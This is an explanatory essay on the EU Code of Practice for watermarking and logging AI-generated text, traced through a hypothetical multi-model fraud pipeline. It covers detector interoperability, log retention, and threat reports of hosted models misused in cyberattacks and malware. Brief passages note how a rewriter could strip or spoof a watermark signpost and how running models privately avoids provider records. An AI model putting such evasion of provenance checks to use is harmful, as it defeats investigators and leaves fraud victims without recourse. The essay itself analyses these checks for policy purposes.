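On 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list, though Article 50 still applies to them if they offer generative systems in the EU. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI text the Code covers, since Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council count the same as OpenAI.

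Signing also doesn't show that a company already watermarks text. Google already marks Gemini's text, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic will mark Claude's text for users everywhere, not only in Europe. OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio in August, according to Axios. In the fraud example, whether A's text carries a watermark therefore depends heavily on which company runs A.

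Under the Code, signatories must provide free detection tools, but they may restrict tests for text watermarks to verified experts until the tests become more reliable. These experts include police, regulators, journalists and independent researchers, so a detective could still check D's post, but a scam victim could not. The user can also download a signed result containing a hash of the tested text and the time. That would help a court confirm which text the detective tested, but not whether the result was correct.

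Public detection tools are behind schedule. On the day the transition period ended, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) quoted Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

For now, an investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a text has to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and can choose from these options:

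- a standard way to send a query to the right detectors
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by several companies
- another solution that works about as well.

The choice affects the risk of a false accusation. If a query goes to ten independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, an innocent text has about a 10% chance of matching at least one. A signpost would send the investigator to a single detector, keeping the risk at 1%, and would show which company to ask for logs. But a rewriter could remove the signpost, or replace it with its own and send the investigator to the wrong company.

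### Logs are optional

Only a log can link a text to an account, but the Code has weaker requirements for logging than for watermarking. According to Freshfields, the first draft called for logging or fingerprinting (storing a compact description of each output for later comparison) "where necessary". The final version makes both optional.

Bontcheva and colleagues also limit what a signatory may log for this purpose. The log can contain only outputs, and the Code creates no general commitment to keep prompts. In the fraud example, an exact search would still find D's post in C's log, but the log wouldn't contain the Spanish translation C received. Even if all the companies kept logs, the investigator would have to search by meaning to get from C back to B, and again from B to A.

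Customers also control what the company logs and for how long. This sensibly protects a newspaper or a hospital, but a fraudster could use it to keep logging to a minimum. The limits apply to logs that a company keeps to recognise its own output. The company may keep separate records for security or abuse investigations, which are likely to be more useful to the police.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Uuk gives the current starting dates as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Writing, translating and shortening messages would not normally count as high-risk, so the rules would probably not cover A, B and C. Even where the rules apply,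 recording an event does not necessarily mean storing the full text.

### Hosted models without usable records

The first side's argument holds only if providers keep records as well as host the models. In 2025, OpenAI's standard developer terms allowed it to keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Approved customers could have zero retention, which meant OpenAI didn't store their text after processing it.

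A log entry kept for 30 days can expire before a fraud investigation reaches it. Suppose A writes the script on 1 March, D posts the summary on 10 March and a victim complains on 25 March. If the police identify provider A and contact it on 5 April, the script is 35 days old and its log entry is gone. The origin model's record is the oldest, and the investigator reaches it last because working backwards through C and B takes time.

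A zero-retention contract makes a hosted model's outputs almost as hard to search as a private model's. Billing records may still show when an account made a call, which could support other evidence, but there is no stored text to compare with D's post. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't affect developers with zero-retention agreements.

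Privacy law is a reason to keep logs only briefly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it for a stated purpose, and chatbot conversations can include details about people's health, debts and families. Keeping everyone's conversations for years in case one contains a fraud script would be hard to justify under that rule. Companies could instead preserve a particular account's records once investigators have a reason to suspect it, but investigators would have to find the account before its records expire.

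China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, do more than the EU's to identify a source. Providers must put their name or code and a reference number for the content in a file's metadata. If a user asks for output without a visible label, the provider must keep a log with information about that user for at least six months. But plain text copied out of a file still loses its metadata. In the United States, California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text, so it would not affect D's post.

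### How much misuse runs on hosted models

Threat reports show that serious attackers use hosted models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The OpenAI reports described earlier cover scam networks that relied on ChatGPT for everyday translation. These cases suggest that large providers hold useful records even when criminals have alternatives.

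They can't show what share of misuse runs on hosted models, though, because a provider sees mainly what happens on its own service. A thousand banned accounts would be consistent with ten private operations or ten thousand. For a better estimate, investigators could take a random sample of harmful texts reported by victims and try to identify which models produced them. They would fail most often on texts from private models, so they would have to report the unsolved cases too.

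Some open-weight models are used through online services that can log requests, so counting them all as unlogged overstates the second side's case. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware called LAMEHUG that got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service. The attackers could have downloaded the model, but they sent their requests to a company that could keep records of them.

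Operators also combine local and hosted models, as in the influence operation described earlier, which ran models locally but used ChatGPT to edit status reports. OpenAI's logs would not contain text that the local models wrote unless somebody pasted it into ChatGPT. But OpenAI apparently learned a good deal about the operation from the status reports, and it could ban the account that submitted them.

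A longer pipeline is more likely to include a model run by a company that keeps logs. If each of four models independently has an even chance of running at such a company, at least one will in 94% of pipelines, but the origin model will in only 50%. An investigator would then usually have some account to start from, but often not the one that requested the script. A careful operator can still run all four models privately, leaving no provider records to search.
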